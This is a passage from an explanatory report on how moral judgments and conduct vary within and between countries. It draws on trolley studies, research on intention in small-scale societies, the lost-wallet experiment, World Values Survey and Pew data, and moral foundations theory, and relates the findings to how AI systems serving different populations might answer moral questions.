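The evidence is too weak to conclude that this combination is peculiar to the West. The researchers planned for 1,800 participants per cluster in the relevant experiment, but after exclusions they had 2,971 in the West, 690 in the South and 323 in the East. They excluded 81% of the whole sample from the main analysis, most often because people already knew the dilemmas. When they included everyone, the combined effect appeared in the East too, though only in the trolley version. Confusion may also have affected the results, since 19% of Eastern participants found the material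 confusing, compared with 9% of Western ones.

Bago and colleagues also predicted that people in collectivist countries would be more sensitive to force and intention together, but their planned analysis did not clearly support this.

The same data suggest that trolley problems measure only part of a person's ethics. Acceptance of the sacrifice correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with a questionnaire measure of willingness to harm some people for the greater good, but at only 0.05 to 0.20 with a measure of impartial concern for everyone's welfare. So a population that refuses to push the man could still care a great deal about distant strangers.

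### Intention and blame

Nearly all the participants in these large trolley studies had internet access, and many had been to college. Anthropologists found a more striking difference when they asked people in small-scale societies whether it matters that someone did harm by accident. It clearly does in Western law and everyday morality. If some societies give intention little weight, they differ from Western ones in how they reach moral judgments as well as in which acts they condemn.

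Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told the same stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including the Hadza hunter-gatherers of Tanzania, the Himba herders of Namibia and villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji. The other two were Los Angeles and the rural European community of Storozhnitsa.

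In the stories, a man struck someone, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or ate forbidden food. He acted on purpose in some versions and by accident in others, such as when he tripped and hit someone or mistook the bag for his own. Other versions did not state his intention but gave him a reason to want or not want the outcome. Participants used five-point scales to rate how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment and what others would think of him.

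On average, intent multiplied the odds of a judgment one step more severe by about 5, but the effect varied between societies. In the researchers' statistical model, the average effect is 1.62 on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation between societies of 0.51. Intent would therefore multiply the odds by e^(1.62 − 0.51), or about 3, in a society one standard deviation below the average, and by about 8 in a society one standard deviation above it.

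Societies differed more sharply on individual stories. Intent mattered most for theft, where it multiplied the odds of a harsher judgment by 20, and societies also varied most in how much weight they gave it in that story. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa judged a deliberate theft or poisoning much more harshly than an accidental one, while intent made little or no difference among the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans. For the food taboo, intent multiplied the odds by only 1.5, and this small effect hardly varied between societies.

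A difference like this could change what an AI system does. Suppose a man contaminates a well with a substance he believes is safe, and the village asks the system whether to punish him. A system serving people in Los Angeles would probably advise against it, while one serving the Hadza might recommend the same penalty as for deliberate poisoning.

The researchers also told stories in which one man hit another for various reasons. Every society largely excused hitting someone in self-defence or to reach a bucket needed to put out a fire. Insanity and the hitter's mistaken belief that he was breaking up a real fight were strong excuses in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa but not on Yasawa. No society excused a man who hit a weak person because he sincerely believed that toughening people up was praiseworthy.

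The model's variances allow a rough comparison with national surveys. For answers to one question about one story, the variance between societies is 1.05 for general severity plus 0.64 for severity towards that particular story. The variance within societies is 0.81 for stable differences between people plus 3.29, the standard value for the remaining variation in a model of this type. The between-society share is therefore

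(1.05 + 0.64) / (1.05 + 0.64 + 0.81 + 3.29) ≈ 29%

This 29% is nearly three times the typical share in surveys of social attitudes. But Barrett's team chose its ten societies for their diversity, and some of the 29% must come from differences in how the societies used the scale.

The anthropologist Dan Sperber made a broader version of that objection in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (2016). He doubted that "bad person" or "punishment" means nearly the same thing in all ten societies. He noted that Yasawans gave about the same mild rating to every act, and suggested that they may have thought it proper to point to the middle of the scale. The theft story also involved strangers, who are rare on Yasawa. In a reply, Clark Barrett accepted that some or even all of the variation might come from how people interpreted the stories.

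Sperber's explanation of the Yasawan answers is probably incomplete, because the same islanders did distinguish self-defence and necessity from other reasons for hitting someone. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) describes another experiment in Fiji that supports the original finding. Indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harm more severely than Indo-Fijians and North Americans did. Drawing attention to people's thoughts beforehand changed the Yasawans' judgments more than the other groups'. The Yasawans seem able to weigh intentions but less inclined to do so unprompted.

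Even so, Barrett and Saxe reject the idea that some societies care less about intentions across the board. In the ten-society data, differences in how societies judged particular stories accounted for about twice as much variation as differences in the overall weight they gave to intent. Americans also ignore intentions in some cases, tending to think that a speeding driver has broken the law whatever the driver intended, and that a business should compensate people it injures by accident. In Madagascar, people believe incest brings disaster even if the couple did not know they were related. But Astuti and Bloch found in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (2015) that the same communities understand the role of intention well when they discuss other kinds of wrongdoing.

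Some of the variation may reflect different circumstances rather than basic disagreement. Barrett and Saxe point out that where water is scarce, people may regard putting anything in a shared well as reckless. They would then blame the man for carelessness, and people in Los Angeles might agree if they depended on the same well. This explanation works less well for the story of the mistaken bag, on which societies differed most.

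Small-scale societies also share tendencies that Western moral philosophy might not predict. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, which compared five small-scale and two large-scale societies, reports that people condemned a wrong less if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority approved of it.

### Economic games

Experimenters can observe how people behave by giving them real money to divide. In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept any amount above zero, so a selfish proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing.

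The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues took this and similar games to 15 small-scale societies. Pure selfishness did not predict behaviour in any of them. Average offers in the ultimatum game ranged from about a quarter of the money to more than half, and people tended to be more generous where they traded more in markets and relied more on cooperation outside the family. Awad and colleagues summarise the research as showing that most people everywhere do not act purely out of self-interest, but that cultures differ in what behaviour they consider fair.

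An offer is an imperfect measure of fairness, because a selfish player who expects others to reject low offers will make a high one. Players also know they are in an experiment, and may treat an unfamiliar game like an exchange they know from daily life.

### The lost-wallet experiment

*Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) tested people who did not know they were being studied. Research assistants handed in 17,303 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries, at the reception desks of banks, cultural venues, post offices, hotels and public offices such as police stations. They claimed to have found each wallet in the street, asked the employee to take care of it and left.

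Each wallet was a transparent card case containing a key, a shopping list and three business cards with a local man's name and an email address. Some held no money, and others held the local equivalent of $13.45. The researchers counted a wallet as reported if someone emailed the owner within 100 days.

People reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. The increase appeared in 38 of the 40 countries and was about the same size whether reporting was rare or common. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. Reporting in those countries rose from 46% with no money to 61% with the smaller sum and 72% with the larger one.

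Cohn and colleagues tested several explanations for this pattern. Security cameras and the presence of other people made no meaningful difference, which counts against fear of being caught. Employees were not keeping the cash and returning the rest, since more than 98% of the money came back in the wallets the team collected. Concern for the owner played a part, since removing the key, which was useful only to the owner, lowered reporting by about 9 percentage points. The researchers attribute the effect of money mainly to people's reluctance to see themselves as thieves.

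National reporting rates differed much more than any of the Moral Machine preferences did. The averages ranged from 14% to 76%, so outcomes in the two most distant countries overlap by only 38%. According to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education site at the University of Texas, Switzerland and Norway had the highest rates, and China and Morocco had the lowest.

This ranking is the most disputed part of the study, because it depends on email. Hung, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized studies in China*, point out that ordinary Chinese citizens seldom use email. In the original experiment, only 7% of the Chinese wallets without money led to an email. Hung's team handed in 660 such wallets in Beijing and Shanghai, with a code that let the finder reach the owner through the messaging app WeChat, and 59.3% led to a call. They warn against comparing the two figures directly, partly because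 their experiment covered only the two largest cities and most of their wallets carried a message intended to encourage reporting.

Another replication, run in China by Yang and colleagues in 2023, supports the same conclusion. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists the study's outcome as mixed in its database of replications. Yang's team received about as few emails as the original team, but recovered many more wallets than the email rate suggested. Some employees had apparently kept the wallet safe without contacting the owner. It is disputed whether this is more common in more collectivist parts of China, because the association disappears when the data are analysed differently.

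Researchers can also mistake suspicion for dishonesty. In an online survey by Hung and colleagues, Chinese participants were more likely to suspect a scam if the wallet was empty than if it held a large sum. A receptionist who ignored an empty wallet may have feared being falsely accused of theft.

So the range from 14% to 76% probably overstates how much countries differ in honesty. Email habits are unlikely to explain the whole range, since much of the variation remained after Cohn and colleagues controlled for national income. But the effect of money is much better evidence than the ranking, because it comes from comparing wallets within the same country, where email habits are the same.

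### Where judgment and conduct agree

People's stated judgments matched their conduct well on the effect of money. In representative surveys by Cohn and colleagues in the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held. People in those countries were also more likely to report a real wallet when it held more money.

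People were much worse at predicting what others would do. A group of 299 people guessed that Americans would report 73% of empty wallets but only 55% of those with $94.15, when in fact the wallets with money were reported more often. Academic economists did somewhat better, but they also failed to predict this increase. An AI system trying to match a population's conduct would therefore get it wrong if it relied on that population's beliefs about its own honesty.

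In trolley problems, people's choices differ from their moral judgments even though the scenarios are hypothetical. Jiang and Harvey cite a study in which 51% chose to sacrifice one person but only 43% considered it acceptable. In another study, 52.5% said they would act and 65.7% said that acting was wrong. If the same people answered both questions, at least 18% said they would do something they considered wrong. None of the intention studies observed behavior, so it is unknown whether the Hadza or the Yasawans punish accidents as harshly as their ratings suggest.

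The gap between norms and conduct may be widest for lost property. People in China told Hung and colleagues about a song that teaches citizens to hand in what they find, so the official norm there is much the same as it would be in Switzerland. If an AI system in each country followed this norm, both would contact the owner of a lost wallet. If they instead copied what most people did in the 2019 experiment, the Swiss system would write to the owner and the Chinese one would not, though it might if the owner had left a WeChat code.

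## What national values surveys show within and between countries

National surveys ask directly about subjects such as sex, divorce, drinking and religion. These make up most of what people have in mind when they say that another country's morals differ from their own, but studies using trolley problems and lost wallets leave them out. Surveys also represent whole populations much better than a website about driverless cars does, because they reach farmers, pensioners and others who are unlikely to visit one. But a survey covers only the questions its designers chose, and that choice affects how deep moral disagreement appears more than almost anything else.

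### The World Values Survey

The World Values Survey has covered more than 90 countries since 1981. In each round, or wave, national teams give a common questionnaire to a new sample, averaging about 1,400 people per country, so the survey can track populations over time but not individuals. The teams aim to represent everyone aged 18 or over who lives in a private household, whatever their citizenship or language. They supply weights to correct small imbalances in age, gender, education and place of residence, but some groups, such as indigenous peoples, may still be missing.

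In the most useful questions for measuring moral disagreement, respondents rate how justifiable an act is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The acts include homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, cheating on taxes, stealing and a man beating his wife. The questionnaire also covers religion, trust, politics and the qualities people want children to learn, such as obedience, hard work and unselfishness.

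The World Values Survey's most recent wave with complete data is the seventh, which ran mainly from 2017 to 2022. The organisers closed it in April 2024 with an update that added India and Uzbekistan. Together with the European Values Study, a partner survey that asks many of the same questions, it covers more than 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions. The eighth wave began in January 2024 and, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*, is planned to end in 2026. The two surveys' joint European interviews were not due until 2026 under their published agreement (European Values Study, 2023). In May 2026 the World Values Survey's news page still listed no international data from the new wave. A few national results have appeared, including a summary of the Greek answers by the research organisation diaNEOsis, but a single country's answers can't show how countries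 differ.

### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey into a well-known two-axis map of world cultures. The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end say that God is very important in their lives, want children to learn obedience and faith, reject abortion, and take strong pride in their nation. The second axis runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first, reject homosexuality, distrust others, and would not sign a petition. Each country appears as a single point at its average position.

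Distance on the map therefore only partly reflects moral disagreement. Two countries can be far apart because people in one trust strangers less or feel less happy.

A map of averages also hides the variety within each country. Inglehart and Welzel defended the use of averages in 2010 by arguing that "cross-national differences dwarf the differences within given societies". The ellipse they drew to show the typical spread of individuals within a country covered only a tiny part of the map. Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt (2013), in *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, dispute the claim for Europe. Two of them had earlier found that average values differed much less between European countries than individuals' values did within each country.

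Magun and his colleagues sorted 61,299 people in 33 countries, including Turkey, Israel and Russia, into six types according to their values. Every country had all six types, though in different proportions, so a Swede and a Ukrainian of the same type could have more in common than two Swedes of different types. The largest type, with 38% of people, had the weakest value preferences. These results don't directly test the map, because they come from a different questionnaire, one about personal values.

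Part of the conflict is probably arithmetical. Each axis of the map combines several questions, and combining questions makes countries look further apart. Suppose that five questions each have 25% of their variation between countries, that national averages on all five rise and fall together, and that within any one country the answers to two of the questions correlate at only 0.2. Now average the five answers for each person. The variance between countries stays at 0.25, because the national differences all point the same way. The variance within countries shrinks, because one person's high and low answers partly cancel out:

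0.75 × (1 + 4 × 0.2) / 5 = 0.27

The between-country share of the combined score is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.27), or 48%, almost twice the share for any single question.

The assumption that national averages move together is realistic. Across 40 questions from the World Values Survey, two dimensions account for 81% of the variation among national averages. A country that accepts divorce more than its neighbours do will probably also accept abortion and euthanasia more. But an AI system usually faces one moral question per request, so the share for single questions is the better guide there.

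### Shared priorities

The strongest survey evidence of moral agreement comes from questions about general values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten kinds, including benevolence (helping the people close to you), universalism (concern for everyone), self-direction, security, conformity, tradition and power. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 56 or 57 specific values, such as honesty or wealth, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance").

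*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared value ratings from representative or nearly representative samples in 13 countries, schoolteachers in 56 and students in 54. On average, all three sets of samples rated benevolence highest, with self-direction and universalism close behind, and power lowest.

To check whether individual countries followed this order, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each country's ten average ratings with those of the other countries. A correlation of 1 would mean the ratings followed exactly the same pattern. The average correlation was 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. In the national samples, even the least typical country, Chile, had a correlation of 0.80.

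The main exception was sub-Saharan Africa. Teachers and students in all the Black African samples rated conformity above every other value and gave unusually little weight to self-direction. African students' ratings correlated on average 0.73 with the worldwide pattern but 0.94 with the pattern in other African countries, so they seem to share a different order of priorities. Students in Fiji and the Philippines had similar priorities. Some of the difference may come from the questionnaire, which asks people to rate abstract words numerically. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers were less reliable than elsewhere.

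Schwartz and Bardi addressed two other possible distortions. To allow for response styles, they shifted each sample's ratings to the same overall average before comparing them. To check whether the order depended on which values the survey listed, they split the list at random into two halves and compared the resulting orders, repeating the process 20 times. The orders agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.82 after correction for the shorter lists.

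In a larger analysis, *Whence differences in value priorities*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) also found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter. They used three data sets, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. People agreed most on values to do with autonomy, competence and relationships, and only conformity varied in a way that would make it a good marker of national culture. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out response styles and the reference-group effect as explanations for this agreement. The reference-group effect is the tendency to judge oneself against one's compatriots, which could hide real differences between countries. For example, an American who values obedience more than her neighbours do might call herself very obedient, even though people in Lagos would not.

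*Examining Variability in Values Attributed to Culture* used personality as a benchmark for how much values vary between cultures, because few people think that culture determines whether someone is outgoing or anxious. Among 144,857 workers in 31 language groups, language accounted for 7–17% of the variation in values and 3–12% of the variation in personality, a difference that was not statistically significant. These figures may be somewhat low for whole populations, because the sample included only workers and a language group can combine countries as different as Spain and Mexico.

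People can agree on priorities and still disagree sharply about what to do. The average ratings of teachers and students correlated at 0.93, yet the two groups differed significantly on eight of the ten kinds of value. A correlation this high arises mostly because nearly everyone rates kindness far above power, and few moral disputes are about that ranking. If a teenager asks for help hiding a relationship from her parents, the conflict is between self-direction and conformity, the two values on which the African samples stood out.

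### Which subjects divide countries

The figures below, from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, cover 87,882 people in 59 countries and can be compared across topics. The third column uses the conversion from the first section to estimate how much the answers of two randomly chosen countries would overlap on a typical question.

| Subject | Average between-country share | Overlap between two random countries |
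|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% | 71% |
| Religion | 26% | 74% |
| Migration | 17% | 80% |
| Corruption | 17% | 80% |
| Economic questions | 13% | 83% |
| Trust | 11% | 84% |
| Science and technology | 9% | 86% |
| Qualities wanted in children | Under 10% | Over 85% |

Countries differ about three times as much on questions about sexuality as on questions about science. But even on sexuality, more than two-thirds of the variation is among people in the same country. Differences between countries accounted for no more than half of the variation on any of the 243 questions compared.

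The order of the subjects hardly changes when the groups compared are towns, regions within countries or large cultural zones instead of countries. It depends more on which countries take part. When the European Values Study adds many more Western countries, the new shares correlate with the old ones at only 0.60. The grouping of questions into subjects is also partly a matter of judgment. For most rows in the table, 20 university-educated native English speakers decided which questions belonged together, and people elsewhere might have sorted them differently.

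Averages for a whole subject can hide exceptions. The qualities people want in children vary little overall, since parents nearly everywhere want responsible children. But obedience, one of those qualities, is among the questions on which countries have diverged most since 1981.

All of these shares probably understate the real differences between countries, because careless or misunderstood answers add to the variation within each country. A person who would choose 3 one day and 5 the next adds to that variation without disagreeing with any of their compatriots. Averaging several questions reduces this problem, which is another reason combined scores separate countries more clearly than single questions do.

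The reason views on sexuality and religion vary so much is uncertain. One suggestion is that evolution allows less variation in some matters than in others. Children die without care, so people everywhere value family, but societies can survive under very different sexual rules. Another is that religion is shaped by more factors than attitudes to science are, and that differences between religions carry over to sexual morality because religions try to regulate it. Researchers proposed both explanations after the results were known, and both still need independent tests.

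### How people can be 93% alike and still opposed

Hanel and colleagues reported that groups of people are on average more than 90% similar, but in one comparison from the same analysis, two countries' answers overlap by only 6%. Both figures are correct, and they differ almost entirely because they compare different things.

| Comparison | Overlap |
|---|---|
| All six ways of grouping people, all 22 variables | 93% |
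| Countries only, all 22 variables | 84% |
| Countries only, the least similar variable | 71% |
| Pakistan and the Netherlands or Sweden, personal and sexual morality | 6% |

The headline figure averages six comparisons, which divide people by gender, age, education, income, religious denomination and country. Women and men overlapped by 97%, and groups that differed in age, education or income by 96%. Countries overlapped by only 84%, but the country comparison makes up one-sixth of the average.

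The next drop in similarity comes from the choice of questions. Ten of the 22 variables were general values of the kind Schwartz studied, and several others concerned trust, democracy or attitudes to old people. Only three measured moral judgments of particular acts: personal and sexual behaviour, dishonest or illegal behaviour, and domestic violence. Personal and sexual behaviour was the least similar of the 22 variables, with an average overlap of about 71%, which matches the estimate for sexuality from the later wave.

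The last step comes from picking the two most distant countries. The score for personal and sexual morality averages answers about seven acts, including abortion and homosexuality. The median score in Pakistan was 1.14, equivalent to answering "never justifiable" (1) for six of the acts and 2 for the seventh. The median in both the Netherlands and Sweden was 7.14. Here the two sides differ in direction as well as strength, since Pakistan's median is near the bottom of the scale and the other two countries' is well above the midpoint.

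Rwanda and Sweden were furthest apart on domestic violence, with answers that overlapped by only 28%. But the average Rwandan answer was 4.5, still on the "not justifiable" side, as were the averages in the other 59 countries. A system that followed the average would give the same answer in all 60 countries when asked whether a man may beat his wife, though perhaps less firmly in Rwanda.

Pairs as distant as Pakistan and Sweden are rare. Of nearly 42,000 comparisons, Hanel and his co-authors found only 274 in which the groups were clearly more different than similar, and all of those were between countries.

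Survey questions about general values tend to produce agreement, because almost nobody opposes kindness in the abstract. Those about particular acts tend to produce disagreement, because researchers have little reason to ask about acts that almost everyone condemns, such as torturing a neighbour for fun. Neither kind represents the full range of moral questions people face. Predicting how often two AI systems would act differently would require knowing how many of their cases resemble disputes about abortion and how many involve ordinary honesty and help, which no values survey was designed to measure.

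### Where majorities flip

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks people whether particular acts are morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest answers, from more than 30,000 people surveyed in 25 countries in the first half of 2025.

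The table shows how often national majorities differ. It counts "acceptable" and "not a moral issue" together, because people who give either answer do not condemn the act. The detailed percentages come from Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026). The last column is a new calculation from the national figures, with every country weighted equally. For an answer that people either give or don't, the between-country share is the variance of the national percentages divided by p(1 − p), where p is their average.

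| Act | Lowest and highest share calling it unacceptable | Countries where a majority condemns it | Countries where a majority does not | No majority | Between-country share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married people having an affair | 53% (France) to 92% (Indonesia, Turkey) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 6% |
| Using contraceptives | 1% (Sweden) to 48% (India) | 0 | 23 | 2 | 15% |
| Getting a divorce | 4% (Sweden) to 65% (India) | 2 | 22 | 1 | 16% |
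| Drinking alcohol | 7% (Sweden, Australia) to 83% (Indonesia) | 5 | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Homosexuality | 5% (Sweden, Germany) to 96% (Nigeria) | 6 | 17 | 2 | 33% |
| Having an abortion | 5% (Sweden) to 93% (Indonesia) | 9 | 14 | 2 | 26% |
| Gambling | 27% (Canada) to 89% (Indonesia) | 10 | 12 | 3 | 14% |
| Viewing pornography (24 countries) | 20% (Japan) to 85% (Indonesia, Nigeria) | 11 | 10 | 3 | 12% |
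| Using marijuana | 19% (Canada) to 91% (Indonesia) | 14 | 7 | 4 | 17% |

For seven of the nine acts, a majority condemns the act in some countries but not in others. A majority condemns affairs in every country. No country has a majority that condemns contraception, although more people in India and Nigeria condemn it than not.

How much countries differ on an act is a poor guide to how often their majorities disagree. Homosexuality divides countries far more than any other act on the list, but opinion in most of them is well to one side of 50%, and the majority condemns it in only six. Pornography has a between-country share of 12%, yet the countries' majorities split almost evenly because opinion is close to 50% in many of them. An AI system that followed the local majority would therefore switch its verdict between countries more often on pornography than on homosexuality. A system that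 took a side only when at least three-quarters of the population agreed would switch more often on homosexuality. It would call homosexuality wrong in four countries and not wrong in 11, but would take a side on pornography only in Indonesia, Nigeria and Japan.

Some of these majorities are too narrow to rely on. Most national samples have about 1,000 people, so a result of 51% could easily be 48% in another sample. This applies to French views on marijuana, Turkish views on abortion and Spanish views on pornography. In other cases there is no majority. In Mexico, for example, 49% condemned gambling and 49% did not.

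Some of the flips occur between countries within East Asia or within Europe. Gambling is unacceptable to 78% of South Koreans but only 40% of Japanese, and to 71% of Italians but 40% of Spaniards. Swedes are the most permissive or among the most permissive on five of the nine acts, yet 59% of them condemn marijuana, compared with 32% of the Dutch. A system that predicted each population's verdicts from its position on a liberal-conservative scale would often be wrong.

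Respondents in the United States and Germany also differed over whether contraception is a moral issue at all. In the United States, 51% said it was not a moral issue and 40% called it morally acceptable. In Germany, 29% said it was not a moral issue and 67% called it morally acceptable. This difference would rarely affect what an assistant did when someone asked about contraception.

Other people think the answer depends on the case. Pew's interviewers did not offer "it depends" as an option, but 26% of Israelis and 20% of Poles still gave that answer about abortion. This explains why neither country has a majority on either side. It also suggests that many people elsewhere chose a simpler answer than they would have liked. An AI system would usually know the circumstances of a particular pregnancy, and two populations that disagree about abortion in general might agree about many individual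 cases.

Countries differed about as much on whether believing in God is necessary to be moral and have good values as they did on homosexuality. Agreement ranged from 10% in Sweden to 99% in Indonesia, and the between-country share was 32%. People who agree that an act is wrong may therefore still disagree deeply about why.

### Do people answer frankly?

People may hide unpopular views from survey interviewers. Nigerians who accept homosexuality and Swedes who disapprove of it, for example, both have reason to give the answer that fits their country's norm. Such answers would tend to make countries look further apart than they are.

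Pew's interview methods could add to the gap between countries in how many people condemn homosexuality. Pew interviewed people face to face in ten countries and by telephone in 13. In Australia and the United States, most people answered online, without having to speak to a stranger. Pew used face-to-face interviews in five of the six countries where a majority condemned homosexuality, and telephone interviews in the sixth, South Korea. But it also interviewed people face to face in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico, where no more than 28% condemned it. The interview method is therefore very unlikely to explain most of the gap.

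Reluctance to answer could substantially change the share of people recorded as condemning homosexuality without changing the majority view. In India, 14% of people did not answer the question, compared with at most 6% in any other country. Even if all of those Indians privately accepted homosexuality, the total who did not condemn it would be 38%, against 59% who did. Only false answers could change the majority view, and in Nigeria almost half the population would have had to lie about its opinion.

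Response styles are a smaller worry here because Pew offered only three answers. Differences between countries account for 33% of the variation in Pew's answers about homosexuality. That is close to the 31% for sexuality in general in the World Values Survey, which measured it mostly on ten-point scales. If response styles had created much of the difference between countries, the two figures should be further apart.

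### Divisions inside countries

Within a country, the majority view in one group can differ from the national majority view. Most Nigerians condemn drinking alcohol, but the share is 82% among Muslims and 42% among Christians. An AI system that followed the national majority on alcohol would give Nigerian Christians a view that most of them do not hold. In Israel, 75% of Muslims and 40% of Jews consider homosexuality unacceptable. Among Mexicans without a secondary education, 70% condemn marijuana, compared with 39% of those who have one. In Spain and South Korea, most women call pornography unacceptable and most men do not.

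Older people are stricter about most of the nine acts, but not all. In Canada, 85% of adults under 40 condemn affairs, compared with 73% of older adults. Views on sexual matters also differ clearly by education. In World Values Survey data, Hanel and his co-authors found that the least and most educated people's scores for personal and sexual morality overlapped by 74%, which means they differed almost as much as the scores of two typical countries.

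People of the same faith differ widely by country on these questions. The share of Christians who call abortion unacceptable is 7% in Sweden, 40% in Spain, 59% in the United States and 85% in Nigeria. Among people with no religion, it is 2% in Sweden and 66% in Brazil. Swedish Christians are much closer to other Swedes than to Nigerian Christians. Among Muslims, 93% in Indonesia call abortion unacceptable, compared with 33% in Israel, where another 38% say it depends. A system that inferred a user's moral views from religion alone could make very large mistakes.

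### Have countries moved apart since 1981?

Values around the world have, on the whole, become less alike, although many social scientists expected trade, technology and mass media to bring them closer together. The evidence comes from 406,185 respondents in 76 countries that took part in at least two waves of the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022.

Forty questions about values appeared in all seven waves. Putting every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 makes the questions comparable, and the standard deviation of the national averages measures how far apart countries are on each one. This spread grew over time for 27 of the 40 questions. From the first wave to the last, it rose by 141% for homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for the importance of obedience in children.

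A second measure, each country's average distance from the middle country on every question, also rose. Among 33 countries with data from the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, the distances were larger in both later decades than in the 1990s, which suggests that the rise was not just due to more unusual countries joining the survey.

Nearly all the fastest-growing differences involve emancipative values, which favour individual choice over obedience to the group. For example, between the survey's first and latest waves in each country, average acceptance of divorce rose from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia and from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan. The share of people who considered obedience an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

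The standard deviation between countries in views on homosexuality has risen by 141% since the first wave, which makes the variance between countries 5.8 times as large. If the between-country share of variance is now 33%, and the spread of opinion within countries has stayed the same, the share in the first wave would have been only about 8%. Countries would then have disagreed about homosexuality no more than they disagree about science today. This estimate is rough, partly because the first wave covered few countries.

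The earlier agreement was mostly agreement that homosexuality was wrong. When nearly everyone answers close to "never justifiable", national averages cannot differ much. National averages then spread apart because people in Europe, the Americas and Oceania became more accepting while averages in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. If the averages in Asia and Africa rise later, the gap will shrink. The divergence could therefore be one stage of a change that eventually reaches most countries, though the data cannot yet show whether it is.

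Greater wealth does not seem to be enough to produce the change. Richer European countries have more distinctive values, but this pattern is not clear in Asia or Africa. Between 2000 and 2020, income per person rose almost identically in Hong Kong and Canada, from about $25,000 to $50,000. Acceptance of homosexuality also rose in both, from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong and from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but the gap between them grew by half.

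The divergence has also slowed. Most of it happened in the first five waves, and the 33 countries with data from all three decades were no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Neighbouring countries have become more alike. The link between proximity and similar values was about twice as strong in the latest wave as in the first. Countries with similar religions also tend to have similar values. Two AI systems serving countries in the same region might therefore differ less than they would have in 1981, while two serving countries on different continents would probably differ more.

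Pew's surveys show that a country's majority view can change within 12 years. In 2013, 59% of Kenyans considered divorce morally unacceptable, but by 2025 only 30% did. In India the share rose from 53% to 65%, mainly because women became more critical of divorce. Disapproval of divorce fell in half of the 22 countries surveyed in both years, and disapproval of homosexuality and abortion fell in several. Small changes in Greece, Hungary, Italy and Poland are hard to interpret because Pew switched from face-to-face to telephone interviews there. The Kenyan change is too large to dismiss, and a system that still followed Kenyan opinion from 2013 would now express a view that most Kenyans no longer hold.

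Since 1981, moral disagreement has grown within some countries and shrunk within others, with no general trend. Countries whose citizens agree with each other tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Norway and Sweden, for example, have a near consensus that divorce and abortion are acceptable. India and South Africa are deeply divided internally, but their national averages are closer to the global middle. An AI system that followed Swedish opinion on homosexuality would satisfy almost all Swedes but clash with systems that followed local opinion in much of Africa and Asia. In South Africa, where 49% condemn homosexuality and 46% do not, a system that followed the larger group would contradict nearly half its users.

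## Moral foundations questionnaires across parties and countries

Values surveys record which acts people condemn, but seldom why. Moral foundations theory tries to explain these judgments with a short list of underlying concerns. Researchers have given its questionnaires to people in dozens of countries and across the political spectrum, so the results can show whether countries differ more than political groups do. That comparison is valid only if the scores measure the same thing in every group, which critics doubt.

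### Five kinds of moral concern

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph introduced moral foundations theory in 2004. They proposed that people everywhere are prepared to develop the same few moral concerns, called foundations, and that each culture builds its own morality on them. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. To count as a foundation, a concern must appear in people's judgments of others, provoke quick emotional reactions, occur widely across cultures, show signs of being innate and fit an evolutionary explanation.

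*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) illustrates moral foundations theory with research on Brahmins in India, who considered it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. Most Westerners see nothing wrong with either. According to the theory, the Brahmin rule comes from a concern with purity that Westerners also have but apply to other things.

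Moral foundations theorists call care and fairness "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity "binding" foundations because they hold groups together.

### How the questionnaire works

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire, published in 2011, has 30 items, six for each foundation. On the 15 relevance items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. On the 15 judgment items, they rate how strongly they agree with a moral statement. All ratings run from 0 to 5, and a foundation's score is the average of its six ratings.

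| Foundation | Sample item | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Care | "Whether or not someone suffered emotionally" | Relevance |
| Fairness | "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others" | Relevance |
| Loyalty | "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country" | Statement from the 2023 revision |
| Authority | "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" | Judgment |
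| Purity | "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed" | Judgment |

The care and authority items appear in *Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality in children's movies*, and the other items are in Atari's paper.

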